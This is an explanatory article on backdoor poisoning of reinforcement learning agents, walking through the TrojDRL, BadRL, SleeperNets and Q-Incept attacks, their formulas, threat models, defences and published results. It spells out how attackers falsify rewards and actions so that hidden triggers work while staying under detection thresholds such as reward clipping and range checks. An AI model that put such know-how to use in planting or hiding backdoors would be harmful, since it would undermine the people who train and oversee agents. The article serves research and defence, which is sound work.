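# Backdoor Poisoning of Reinforcement Learning Agents, and the Case for a Common Benchmark

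## How an agent learns from rewards, and how its training can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that scores best. Engineers use this method to train game players, robots, driving systems and language models. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker who can alter part of what the agent learns from plants a hidden rule, so that the trained agent does its job normally until a chosen signal appears and then does whatever the attacker picked. Researchers have planted such rules in agents that play Atari games, trade bitcoin, steer simulated cars and drive a small physical robot. Because the tasks and the assumptions about what the attacker can alter differ between studies, it is hard to say which attacks are serious and which defences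 would stop them. Whether a shared benchmark could settle that is an open question.

### Rewards, returns and policies

A driving agent is at a crossing, and another car is about to pass in front of it. The agent observes its own position and speed and the other car, which together make up the state, s. It can wait or accelerate. After each action, the environment returns a reward, r, and moves to a new state. The transitions are the probabilities of reaching each next state, given the current state and the action. In this example, waiting earns 0 now and then 10 for crossing safely once the other car has gone. Accelerating earns 1 now for making progress and then −100 for the collision.

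Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, waiting has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and accelerating has a return of 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, so accelerating would have the higher return.

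The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π, which is now usually a neural network; π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward if the agent keeps to its policy, so it depends on both the state and the policy. The crossing has a value of 9 for an agent that always waits, but 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−89) = −0.8 for one that waits with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. Researchers call the states, actions, rewards, transitions and γ together a Markov decision process, or a "task".

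Two training algorithms recur in the attack papers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes of deliberately limited updates on that batch. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the older algorithm, DQN, which stores past steps in a replay memory and draws random samples from it to train a network that predicts the return of each action. Both are old for the field, but attack papers from 2026 still target them.

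Mnih and colleagues also clipped the rewards during training, turning every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, whose scores differ greatly in scale. However, it also meant that the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. At the crossing, clipping would give waiting a return of 0.9 and accelerating a return of 0.1. Waiting would still have the higher return, but the gap would shrink from 98 to 0.8, so an attacker who wants the agent to accelerate would have a much smaller gap to overcome. Clipping is one source of reward limits, the lowest and highest rewards that an environment or its training code allows.

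### From a patched photograph to a patched observation

Backdoors in neural networks began with image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs and poisoned its training set with pictures that carried a small sticker and a false label. The trained network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean signs, but it misclassified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. When they retrained the network to read Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average whenever the sticker was present. They worried about the common practices of paying someone else to train a network and downloading a trained one. An owner who checks such a network on clean photographs sees nothing wrong, because none of them has the sticker. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) wrote in their survey *Backdoor Learning* that almost all later backdoor attacks by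 poisoning built on the *BadNets* method.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Triggerless poisoning also alters the training data, but the attacker doesn't need to add anything when the model is used. In the image literature, it typically makes a model misclassify one particular, unaltered photograph, according to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that covered both kinds of attack. In reinforcement learning, "poisoning" sometimes means only attacks that lower overall performance. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Fox in the Henhouse*. They study backdoors instead because an owner often notices a drop in performance at once, while a backdoor can go unnoticed until someone uses it.

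This method has to be adapted for agents. To poison a classifier, the attacker labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit" and lets the classifier train on it. An agent's records instead show what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed, so they contain no correct answers to falsify. To plant "accelerate when the sticker is there", the attacker has to make accelerating bring more reward than waiting whenever the sticker is there, and the obvious way to do that is to tamper with the reward.

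The amount of reward tampering needed to teach an agent a bad action depends on the action's later consequences. Unlike a classifier's label, an action can affect later rewards, which training also counts. If accelerating at the crossing leads to a crash worth −100 one step later, a bonus of 5 won't teach the agent to accelerate. The delay can be much longer in real tasks, where Mnih and colleagues point out that thousands of steps can separate an action from its reward. TrojDRL, the 2019 attack on Atari agents, added a fixed bonus regardless of later consequences, while *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) adjusted the reward to account for them.

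An agent's training data also change as it learns, unlike a classifier's fixed set of photographs, because its current policy determines which states it visits next. If moving left is currently the best action, the agent will mostly collect experience from the left side of the screen. This makes the attack harder in at least two ways. First, a tampered reward changes the policy and therefore the experience the agent gathers, so the agent may end up worse at its ordinary task, which would reveal the attack. Second, the agent has to try the target action when the trigger is present before any reward can reinforce it. Some attacks avoid the second problem by overwriting the agent's action during training, though Rathbun and colleagues consider those attacks easier to detect.

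### Two goals and three measurements

The attacker wants the backdoor to work and wants nobody to notice it. *SleeperNets* puts both wishes into formulas. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the poisoned policy, and π the policy that the same algorithm would have learned from clean training. The first goal is a high probability of the target action in triggered states, averaged (𝔼) over states:

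maximise 𝔼[ π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) ]

The second is little change in value in clean states:

minimise 𝔼[ |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)| ]

Here V(s; π) is the value of s under policy π, and both values refer to the original, untampered task. At the crossing, the first formula requires the agent to accelerate almost always when it sees the sticker, whether or not this causes a crash. The second requires the value of the same crossing without the sticker to stay close to 9.

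Some actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, and an agent will rarely match a target number exactly. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the first goal with a small expected distance between the agent's action and the target. In either version, the second goal only compares how well two agents perform, so an attack could fully meet it even if the training log were full of bizarre rewards. The *SleeperNets* paper acknowledges that its reward changes can grow large enough for a victim who scans for outliers to find them.

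Attack success rate, which measures the first goal, is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. To measure it, Rathbun and colleagues let the agent play an ordinary episode (one run of the task from start to finish), added the trigger to every observation and calculated the probability of the target action. The rate should be compared with a baseline, because if the target action is accelerating, an agent that already accelerates on 60% of steps would score 60% without a backdoor. The rate also doesn't measure harm, since accelerating on an empty road does no harm. Liu and colleagues report the damage separately. Their trigger worked more than 90% of the time at its best, and the victim's total reward fell by over 80%.

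Papers usually measure the second goal by benign return, the poisoned agent's return with no trigger present, and compare it with a clean agent's return. The name varies, and *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls it benign task performance. This measure can be noisy. On one simulated driving task in *SleeperNets*, the poisoned agents kept 96.5% of the clean return on average, but the standard deviation was 25.4 points, so a modest loss of skill could easily go unnoticed.

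Poisoning rate is the share of training steps or examples that the attacker alters, and a lower rate generally means a stealthier attack. The *SleeperNets* experiments needed less than 0.05%, while Liu and colleagues needed about 3%. These rates are not a fair comparison of the attacks' efficiency, because the two attackers could alter quite different things. Papers also count poisoned steps differently. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* counts only the states in which the trigger appears, and leaves out the several steps after the agent ignores the target action, when the simulator also scrambles the agent's actions.

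### Where the attacker gets in

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change, and what the defender has to work with. Most of the older attacks assume an intruder on the machine where training happens. One version changes observations and rewards step by step during an episode, without knowing how the episode will turn out. Another waits until the episode is over, reads the complete record and chooses which steps to alter. *SleeperNets* introduced the second version and maintained that it required no more access than the first. Two years later, Rathbun and colleagues, in a paper that shares all three authors with *SleeperNets*, described the second version as needing a more pervasive attacker, often one with malware that can reach the training machine's memory.

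Liu and colleagues criticize the whole family of attacks more harshly, arguing that anyone with that much access would not need a backdoor. That goes a little far, because a backdoor travels with the policy wherever the owner deploys it, whereas an intruder loses access once the owner discovers the break-in or wipes the machine. But they are right that these attacks assume a lot of access, and most of the recent work looks for attacks that need less.

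An attacker can poison an agent's training through a stored dataset or a simulator. Some agents learn entirely from recorded experience, so whoever supplies the recording can alter it without access to the training machine. BAFFLE, an attack from 2024, works this way. Common robotics simulators receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code computes the rewards, so a malicious simulator developer can neither see nor change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues still planted backdoors under that restriction, and transferred one to a wheeled robot, which accelerated into another robot at a crossing.

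The attacker can also be another agent. People who train an agent to compete or cooperate often download a ready-made opponent or partner. Liu and colleagues built one that makes only legal moves. When the victim obeys the trigger, the downloaded agent rewards it by playing to lose.

Finally, an attacker can tamper with shared code or finished policies. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) modified a rollout buffer, the component of a training library that holds fresh experience. Every policy trained with the modified component inherits the backdoor, including one retrained from scratch. In a second attack, they edited the weights of a finished policy directly, without any training data. Ma and colleagues consider a slower method, in which the attacker downloads a released agent, trains it further to add a backdoor, and publishes it again.

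### Kinds of defence

A defender's options depend on how the backdoor gets in. Li and colleagues observe that a defender who trains on a third party's dataset can still clean the data, but one who only queries a third party's model controls little beyond the inputs.

Input cleaning processes each observation to disable the trigger before the policy receives it. Trigger search tries to reconstruct the hidden pattern from the model itself, as Neural Cleanse does for image classifiers. Retraining continues the agent's training on trusted experience to overwrite the backdoor, but Vyas and colleagues argue that retraining must fail if the defender reuses the corrupted code. Run-time monitoring checks the deployed agent's behaviour and intervenes when it looks wrong; *BehaviorGuard* (2026) is one such online defence. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) also works at run time, using Monte Carlo planning to simulate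 possible futures before the agent acts.

Most defences are empirical, meaning they have been shown to work only against the attacks their designers tried. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, may get past them. Certified defences come with a proof, but Li and colleagues found that they generally perform worse in practice, where the proof's assumptions usually do not hold.

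## TrojDRL and SleeperNets: planting a backdoor by changing rewards

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues were among the first to plant backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, which they did by falsifying rewards in Atari games. They posted *TrojDRL* (2019) as a preprint and presented a revised version at a conference in 2020. Their agents are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still compare new attacks with TrojDRL. Most later work is aimed at fixing its weak point, the size of the false reward.

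### A grey square in the corner of the screen

The TrojDRL agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. Training makes an action more likely when it does better than the agent's average in the same state. Researchers call this margin the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

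The trigger was a 3×3-pixel grey square in the top left corner of the screen, where it covered nothing the agent needed. At regular intervals during training, the attacker pasted the square into the observation, then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. Kiourti and colleagues scaled all rewards to between −1 and 1, so no genuine reward could exceed the attacker's +1.

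The penalty matters as much as the bonus. If the attacker only gives +1, the critic learns to assign a high value to any screen with the square. V(s) then rises along with Q(s, a), so the target action has little advantage. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the −1 on Breakout, the attack failed.

TrojDRL tests attackers with different powers. The "weak" attacker changes only observations and rewards, so it must wait for the agent to choose the target action on its own. The "strong" attacker also overwrites the agent's action, alternating between the target action and another so that the agent gets plenty of examples of both. TrojDRL also tests an untargeted attack, in which the attacker substitutes random actions whenever the trigger square is present and rewards each with +1. Because no action is rewarded more than another, the trained agent behaves almost at random when it sees the square.

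Changing 20,000 of 80 million training steps, a poisoning rate of 0.025%, was enough for the targeted attacks. The untargeted attack needed between 80,000 and 320,000 steps, depending on the game. In all five games that Kiourti and colleagues report, the targeted agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was present.

Since the target action may be harmless, TrojDRL also reports how many triggered screens in a row an agent survived before losing a life. On Breakout, a clean agent lasted 822 screens on average and a poisoned one 24. The ball takes about 20 screens to return to the paddle, so the poisoned agent typically missed the next ball. The weak attacker did almost as well, with an average of 27 screens. The results for Space Invaders are much less clear. The clean agent lasted 221 screens and the poisoned one 75, with standard deviations of 257 and 94. On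 Crazy Climber, the score shows more damage than the survival time does. The poisoned agent lasted 423 screens against the clean agent's 664, but it gained no points, while the clean agent gained 13,870.

The attack was also sensitive to when the attacker poisoned steps and how many. On Breakout, it failed when the attacker concentrated the same 20,000 poisoned steps at the start, middle or end of training instead of spreading them out. When the attacker poisoned a million steps, the agent never learned to play the game.

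### Poisoning only the moments that matter

TrojDRL chooses its moments by the clock, and many of them are a waste. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, pointed out that a wrong move at the start of a game of Breakout may have no effect on whether the agent fails. They proposed to poison only the states where the target action does the most damage, and measured the damage with an "attack value":

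attack value of s = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, a⁺)

Q* is the expected return if the agent takes a given action and then plays optimally. At the crossing from the previous section, waiting is worth 9 and accelerating is worth −89, so the attack value of "accelerate" is 98. On an empty road it would be close to zero. The BadRL attacker keeps a list of the attack values seen so far and poisons a state only if its attack value ranks near the top. The attacker later uses the same ranking to decide when to show the trigger to the trained agent.

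To compute these values, the attacker needs a good estimate of Q*, and therefore a simulator of the victim's task. Cui and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a driving system could collect data by driving in the same area. Rathbun and colleagues consider this unlikely when the victim trains on a private task. That seems right for most companies, but less so for anyone who trains on a public simulator.

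BadRL also computes its trigger instead of using a hand-drawn patch. The attacker adjusts the pattern until triggered examples produce updates to the policy network that resemble those from clean examples. Ordinary training then helps preserve the backdoor, which it might otherwise have erased. Cui and colleagues call their attacker "black-box", meaning that it doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm. But as Rathbun and colleagues point out, computing those updates requires access to the policy network, so the label understates the access the attacker needs.

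With poisoning rates of 0.002% to 0.003%, BadRL reached an attack success rate of 100% on Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. TrojDRL reached 99.4% on Pong but only 26.8% on Breakout, 35.3% on Qbert and 15.9% on Space Invaders. On Breakout, the BadRL attacker reduced the agent's score by 85% while showing the trigger on fewer than 1 in 200 screens. These results are strong, but TrojDRL apparently had about a tenth of the poison that its own designers had used. The comparison therefore shows that BadRL needs less poison, but not that TrojDRL fails on those games, where Kiourti and colleagues had reported near-perfect success.

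Cui and colleagues also proved that a successful backdoor policy exists as long as the trigger never occurs naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. The proof shows that someone could alter the task to make the backdoor policy the best one, but not that adding a small fixed reward is enough to do so. They set the bonus to the smallest positive reward in each game, and their evidence that this suffices comes from those same four Atari games.

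### Why a fixed reward fails

TrojDRL and BadRL both use static reward poisoning, in which the attacker picks a number c before training and uses it at every triggered step:

reward = +c for the target action, −c for any other action

This ignores whatever happens next. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give a small task that shows the problem. The agent has two actions in its starting state. The target action ends the episode and earns nothing. The other action earns nothing at once, but 1 on every later step, forever. With γ = 0.99, it has a return of

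0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99

Now the attacker adds the trigger to the starting state. The target action earns c and nothing afterwards. The other action costs the agent c at once, but it still leads to the 99. The target action is therefore better only if

c > 99 − c, which means c > 49.5

TrojDRL's c = 1 would fail here, since the target action would return 1 and the other action 98. Even with c = 40, the returns would be 40 and 59. The required c grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the other action is worth 999, and the attacker needs a c above 499.5. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any c the attacker fixes in advance, there is some task in which the agent does better by ignoring the trigger.

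±1 probably worked so well on Atari because one wrong move there usually lowers the return very little. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato note that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. In the example, a c of 1 would be enough if the other action led to a return of 1.5 instead of 99.

An attacker might respond by choosing a very large c, but this creates a different problem by distorting the agent's ordinary behaviour. An agent that obeys the trigger collects +c each time it appears, so it can expect more bonuses from a longer episode. Suppose the agent can reach a goal worth 10 by a fast path with one intermediate step or a slow path with two. Without poisoning, the fast path is worth 0.99² × 10 = 9.80 and the slow one 0.99³ × 10 = 9.70, so the agent takes the fast path. Now let c be 50, just enough for the previous example, and let the trigger appear on 0.5%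 of steps. Each intermediate step adds an expected bonus of 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, which makes the fast path worth 10.05 and the slow path 10.20. The agent therefore learns to take the slow path even when it sees no trigger, and its benign return falls.

In general, a detour of one step pays whenever

βc > (1 − γ)G

where β is the poisoning rate and G is the reward at the goal. The left side is the expected bonus, and the right side is what the agent loses by arriving one step later. With the numbers above, the detour pays once c exceeds 20. So if a single task contained both situations, no fixed reward would work at this poisoning rate, because the backdoor would need a c above 49.5 and the clean behaviour would need one below 20. The attacker could lower the poisoning rate to make the detour less attractive, but then the agent would see fewer examples from which to learn the backdoor.

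The same tension appeared when Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL on Car Racing, a simulated driving game. With c = 5, the attack success rate was 18.1% and the agent kept 96.2% of the clean return. Doubling c to 10 raised the success rate to 73.0%, but the agent kept only 26.6% of the clean return, so an owner would be unlikely to deploy it.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in a wider test in *UNIDOOR*. They tried different values for TrojDRL's fixed reward on 38 combinations of task, trigger and target action, built on six standard tasks. Their score combined the attack's success with the agent's clean performance, so an attack had to do well on both. No single value worked for every combination, and the attack failed outright on some. *UNIDOOR* instead adjusts the reward during training, according to how well the agent is currently doing at the ordinary task and at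 the backdoor.

### The SleeperNets remedy: cancel the future

*SleeperNets* replaces the fixed reward with a calculated one, a method that Rathbun and colleagues call dynamic reward poisoning. If later rewards are what tempts the agent away from the target action, the attacker can subtract them. When the agent takes action a in a triggered state and moves on to state s′, the attacker sets the reward to

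r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV′(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. V′(s′) is the value of the next state in the poisoned task, under the agent's current policy. The agent then goes on to collect its future rewards as usual, which are worth γV′(s′) on average, and its expected return from the triggered state is

r′ + γV′(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

The future has cancelled out. The target action is worth exactly 1 and everything else exactly 0, however good or bad the consequences. If the policy picks the target action with probability 0.7, the triggered state is worth 0.7, and in general

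V′(δ(s)) = π(a⁺ | δ(s))

In the example with γ = 0.99, the state after the good action gives a reward of 1 on every step, so it has a value of 100. The attacker sets the reward for the good action to 0 − 0.99 × 100 = −99, which cancels the discounted future value of 99 and leaves the action with a total value of 0. The target action ends the episode, so there is no future value to subtract and its reward is 1. The agent therefore chooses the target action, and it would do so at any γ.

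This creates a new problem one step earlier. Without the trigger, the starting state in the example is worth 99, but with the trigger it is now worth at most 1. To the agent, any action that happened to lead to a triggered state would look like a disaster, and it would learn to avoid perfectly good actions. The attacker therefore also changes the reward on the step before, where the agent is still in a clean state and is about to enter a triggered one:

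r′ = r − γV′(δ(s′)) + γV′(s′)

Here r is the genuine reward, s′ is the next state without the trigger and δ(s′) is the same state with it. The correction subtracts the discounted value of the triggered state and adds the discounted value of the clean one. Suppose that the genuine reward for the step into the starting state is 0, that the clean state is worth 99, and that the agent already obeys the trigger, so the triggered state is worth 1. The attacker sets the reward to 0 − 0.99 × 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 97.02. Adding the discounted value of the triggered state, 0.99, gives 98.01, the same total the agent would have expected without the trigger.

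With this correction, every clean state has the same value in the poisoned task as in the original, whatever policy the agent follows. A triggered next state now counts the same as its clean version, so the gap between a clean state's values in the two tasks equals γ times the average gap at the clean states that could come next. The largest gap can therefore be no larger than γ times itself, and because γ is below 1, it must be zero.

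### What the theorems prove, and what they assume

Rathbun and colleagues use these results to prove two theorems, one for each of the attacker's goals. For attack success, they prove that a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. For stealth, they prove that a policy is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An agent that learns an optimal policy for the poisoned task will therefore take the target action in every triggered state and still perform optimally in the original task.

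The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs naturally. If it did, the same observation could come with a genuine reward on one occasion and a false one on another. Rathbun and colleagues say that a rare trigger is enough in practice. The proofs also assume that each triggered observation corresponds to exactly one clean observation. A patch that hid an important part of the screen would break this assumption, because two different situations could then look identical.

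Three further conditions matter more for judging how serious the attack is. The attacker has to know V′, the value of each state under the agent's current policy. The attacker also has to be free to write any reward, however large. And the agent has to reach an optimal policy, whereas a real neural network trained for a limited time only gets near one. The false rewards depend on V′, which changes as the agent learns, so the poisoned task keeps shifting during training. The theorems establish which policies would be optimal, but evidence that PPO or any other algorithm will find one has to come from experiments.

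### Why it helps to see the whole episode

An attacker who tampers during play can't use either formula, because both depend on rewards that the agent hasn't earned yet. The *SleeperNets* attacker waits until the episode ends, then adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step. This sum is a noisy estimate of the state's value, since one episode may go unusually well or badly, but it is right on average. The attacker also doesn't need the private simulator that BadRL requires. The attacker then picks a small random share of the steps, adds the trigger to their stored observations, changes their rewards and lets training continue on the altered record.

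SleeperNets also differs from TrojDRL in that the agent never sees the trigger while it is playing. The agent chose all its recorded actions from clean observations, so the tampering can't change what happens in an episode while it is under way.

The published attack also has two adjustable numbers that the theory doesn't require. One scales the bonus and penalty, like c in TrojDRL. The other, α, sets how much of the future value the attacker subtracts, from none at α = 0 to all at α = 1. Subtracting all of it follows the theory most closely, but produces larger and more varied rewards, which may be harder for a neural network to learn from. The choice of α also affects how to interpret the results.

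### The comparison on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on agents trained with PPO. They began with Breakout and Q*bert, found both "highly susceptible" to poisoning, and then focused mostly on four other tasks: Car Racing, Safety Car (a robot car that has to reach a goal), Highway Merge (merging on a motorway) and bitcoin trading. On the image-based tasks, the trigger was a small checkerboard at the top of the screen. For the robot car, it was distance readings that implied four vases around the car, although the simulation contains only one.

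The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by its benign return as a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
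| Safety Car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

SleeperNets was the only attack to reach 100% on every task. The attacks with fixed rewards did best where a single bad action does little harm, as the theory predicts. In the trading task, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin, although the price mostly rose during the period the data covered. The agent can reverse the bet the next day, and TrojDRL still reached 97.5%. On Highway Merge, the target action was to merge right when the agent should be moving left to make room, which can easily cause a crash. TrojDRL reached 57.2% there, and BadRL almost nothing. BadRL also failed because very few states on Highway Merge have a high attack value, so the attacker hardly poisoned anything.

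The table uses modified versions of TrojDRL and BadRL. Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL without its ability to overwrite actions, and BadRL with a hand-made trigger instead of a computed one. These changes were reasonable for comparing ways of changing the reward under similar access, but the hand-made trigger probably explains much of BadRL's poor showing. BadRL scored 47.2% on Q*bert here, while Cui and colleagues had reported 100% for the full version with far less poison.

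SleeperNets was also tested with more settings than the older attacks. Each figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, and the table shows each attack's best result over two values of c. Those values were fair to the older attacks, since Rathbun and colleagues picked them from the range in which TrojDRL and BadRL worked best. But on most tasks they also tried three values of α for SleeperNets, so its best result was selected from six combinations rather than two.

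Three runs are very few for an attack that tends to work either completely or not at all. In one setting on the trading task, SleeperNets averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, as two perfect runs and one total failure would. A less favourable setting on Highway Merge averaged 33.5% with the same spread, which is consistent with one success and two failures. A perfect score over three runs is good evidence that the attack can work, but an attacker who has only one try and doesn't know the best settings should expect worse results.

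The detailed results also show that subtracting the future value explains some of these successes but not others. On Car Racing, it clearly made the difference, since SleeperNets reached only about 23% without subtraction and 97% to 100% with full subtraction. The most striking gap in the table, 100% against TrojDRL's 57.2% on Highway Merge, is not evidence for subtraction, because the 100% appears to come from runs with α = 0, in which the attacker used a plain ±c in triggered states, as in TrojDRL. SleeperNets' lead there must come from its corrected preceding reward, its complete record of each episode, or both, and the experiments don't separate the two.

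SleeperNets also needed less poison on that task. At α = 0 and c = 40, it reached 95% success at a poisoning rate of 0.25%. TrojDRL passed 90% only at ten times that rate, and the agent then lost about 11% of its return. At 0.1%, neither attack worked, with success rates of 1.1% for SleeperNets and 4.7% for TrojDRL. (The appendix table with these numbers seems to have the labels of TrojDRL and BadRL swapped; the main text makes clear which is which.) Even SleeperNets fails below some poisoning rate, which differs between tasks. On Breakout, the rate fell to 0.001% by the end of training because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the backdoor was working perfectly. To know when to stop, an attacker would have to test the half-trained policy on triggered observations, which requires more than the ability to edit records.

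### What later attacks have changed

These experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and attack methods have since developed in several ways. Rathbun and colleagues used simple triggers and did not establish how much the choice of trigger matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, found that it matters a great deal. On tasks where the agent observes a list of numbers instead of a picture, they changed which number carried the trigger and what value it took. Both the attack's success and the agent's ordinary performance varied widely, sometimes falling to complete failure. Timing also mattered. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a backdoor introduced at the very start of training took hold quickly, but the agent never learned to hop. Their method calculates the best timing, position and value for the trigger, and it reached success rates of 97% to nearly 100% on four of the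 tasks with PPO. A low success rate in an older paper may therefore be due as much to a badly chosen trigger as to a badly chosen reward.

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2026, stays closer to SleeperNets. Its attacker also works from finished episodes and calculates the rewards, but poisons the most influential steps instead of random ones and hides the trigger in the parts of the observation the agent is least sensitive to. The attack succeeded almost every time on 12 Atari games. But these games are a weak test if they are as easy to poison as Breakout and Q*bert were in 2024.

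All of these attackers can write the trigger directly into the agent's observations. On a physical robot, an attacker may be able to put a printed pattern in front of the camera but can't change the robot's other sensor readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) presents printable triggers designed for this case. They consistently outperformed existing attacks on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

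The main weakness of SleeperNets is still the size of its rewards. In the example with γ = 0.99, every genuine reward is 0 or 1, and the attacker has to write −99 into the record. The rewards in real experiments are less extreme but still conspicuous. On Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A victim who clips rewards, as Mnih and colleagues did, could stop both attacks without noticing them.

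## Q-Incept: a backdoor that works when rewards are limited

At ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, Rathbun and colleagues presented Q-Incept, an attack that keeps its false rewards within the task's own range, so that clipping doesn't erase them. A victim who wants to catch SleeperNets or TrojDRL, and not just block them by clipping, can use a simple range check:

flag the reward r if r < L or r > U

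Here L and U are the lowest and highest rewards the task can give. A genuine reward never falls outside this range, so the check never flags one, and it doesn't affect what the agent learns. Rathbun and colleagues therefore tested every attack under reward limits, so the attacker could write any reward from L to U but no others.

### What the limits take away

In the previous section's example with γ = 0.99, the target action earns nothing, while the other action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of 99. TrojDRL could still make the agent prefer the target action with c = 50, and SleeperNets could do so by setting the other action's reward to −99. If the training code clips rewards to between 0 and 1, TrojDRL's 50 becomes 1, while its −50 and SleeperNets' −99 become 0. Under either attack, the target action is then worth 1 and the other action 99, so the agent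 ignores the trigger.

TrojDRL's stronger version, which also overwrites the agent's actions during training, has the same problem. It makes the agent try the target action more often, but each try still ends the episode with a return of 1.

Reward limits don't stop every attack that changes only rewards. The most such an attacker can do is to give U for the target action and L for any other, and this is enough if

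U − L > γ × (value of the state after the other action − value of the state after the target action)

At the crossing from the first section, genuine rewards run from −100 to 10, so the left side is 110. The next state is worth −100 after accelerating and 10 after waiting, so the right side is 0.9 × 110 = 99. The attacker can still teach the agent to accelerate. Limits don't protect an agent from an action that only leads to one bad reward on the next step, because that reward can't differ from a good one by more than U − L. Limits help when a bad action makes the agent lose many later rewards, as in the earlier example with 99.

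An earlier theoretical study reached a similar conclusion for triggerless poisoning. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who wants the agent to follow a particular policy everywhere and interferes only when the agent departs from it. They proved that when rewards are bounded, changing only the rewards must fail in some tasks, and changing only the actions must fail in others, but an attacker who changes both can always succeed. Whenever the agent chooses an action that differs from the target policy's, the attacker carries out the policy's action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent's choice then leads to the same next state as the policy's action but earns a lower reward.

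### Crediting the target action with another action's outcome

Q-Incept also combines false rewards with false actions, but it makes the target action look good instead of making the alternatives look bad. Like the SleeperNets attacker, the Q-Incept attacker waits for an episode to end and then edits the stored record. Suppose that in the example, the agent took the other action and then received a reward of 1 on every step. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the stored action to the target action. In the edited record, those rewards appear to result from taking the target action when the trigger was present.

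The attacker also raises the reward for that step from 0 to 1, which is within the limits. The target action now appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100, while the other action is still worth 99. The target action looks better at any γ, because both actions now appear to lead to the same future rewards and the target action has the higher immediate reward. When the trained agent later sees the trigger, it takes the target action and the episode ends with no reward.

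In Q-Incept, the agent never took the falsified action, whereas overwriting in TrojDRL makes the agent take the target action during training and experience the consequences. Rathbun and colleagues call Q-Incept's technique adversarial inception, after the idea of planting a false memory.

### The two theorems

The theory describes an idealised version of this trick that changes the task. When the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the environment responds as if the agent had taken the best available action. The attacker also adds a bonus for taking the target action in triggered states and a penalty for taking any other action.

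Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this poisoned task. The first, on attack success, is that the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. The second, on stealth, is that a policy is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

The stealth result is a little weaker than the one for SleeperNets, because Inception preserves values in clean states only for optimal policies, while SleeperNets preserves them for every policy. At the crossing, an agent that accelerates by mistake 10% of the time has a value of −0.8. If it obeys the trigger in the poisoned task, it gets the outcome of waiting, which is worth 9 before the bonus. A suboptimal agent can therefore do better in the poisoned task than in the original, while an optimal agent gains nothing because it would have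 waited anyway.

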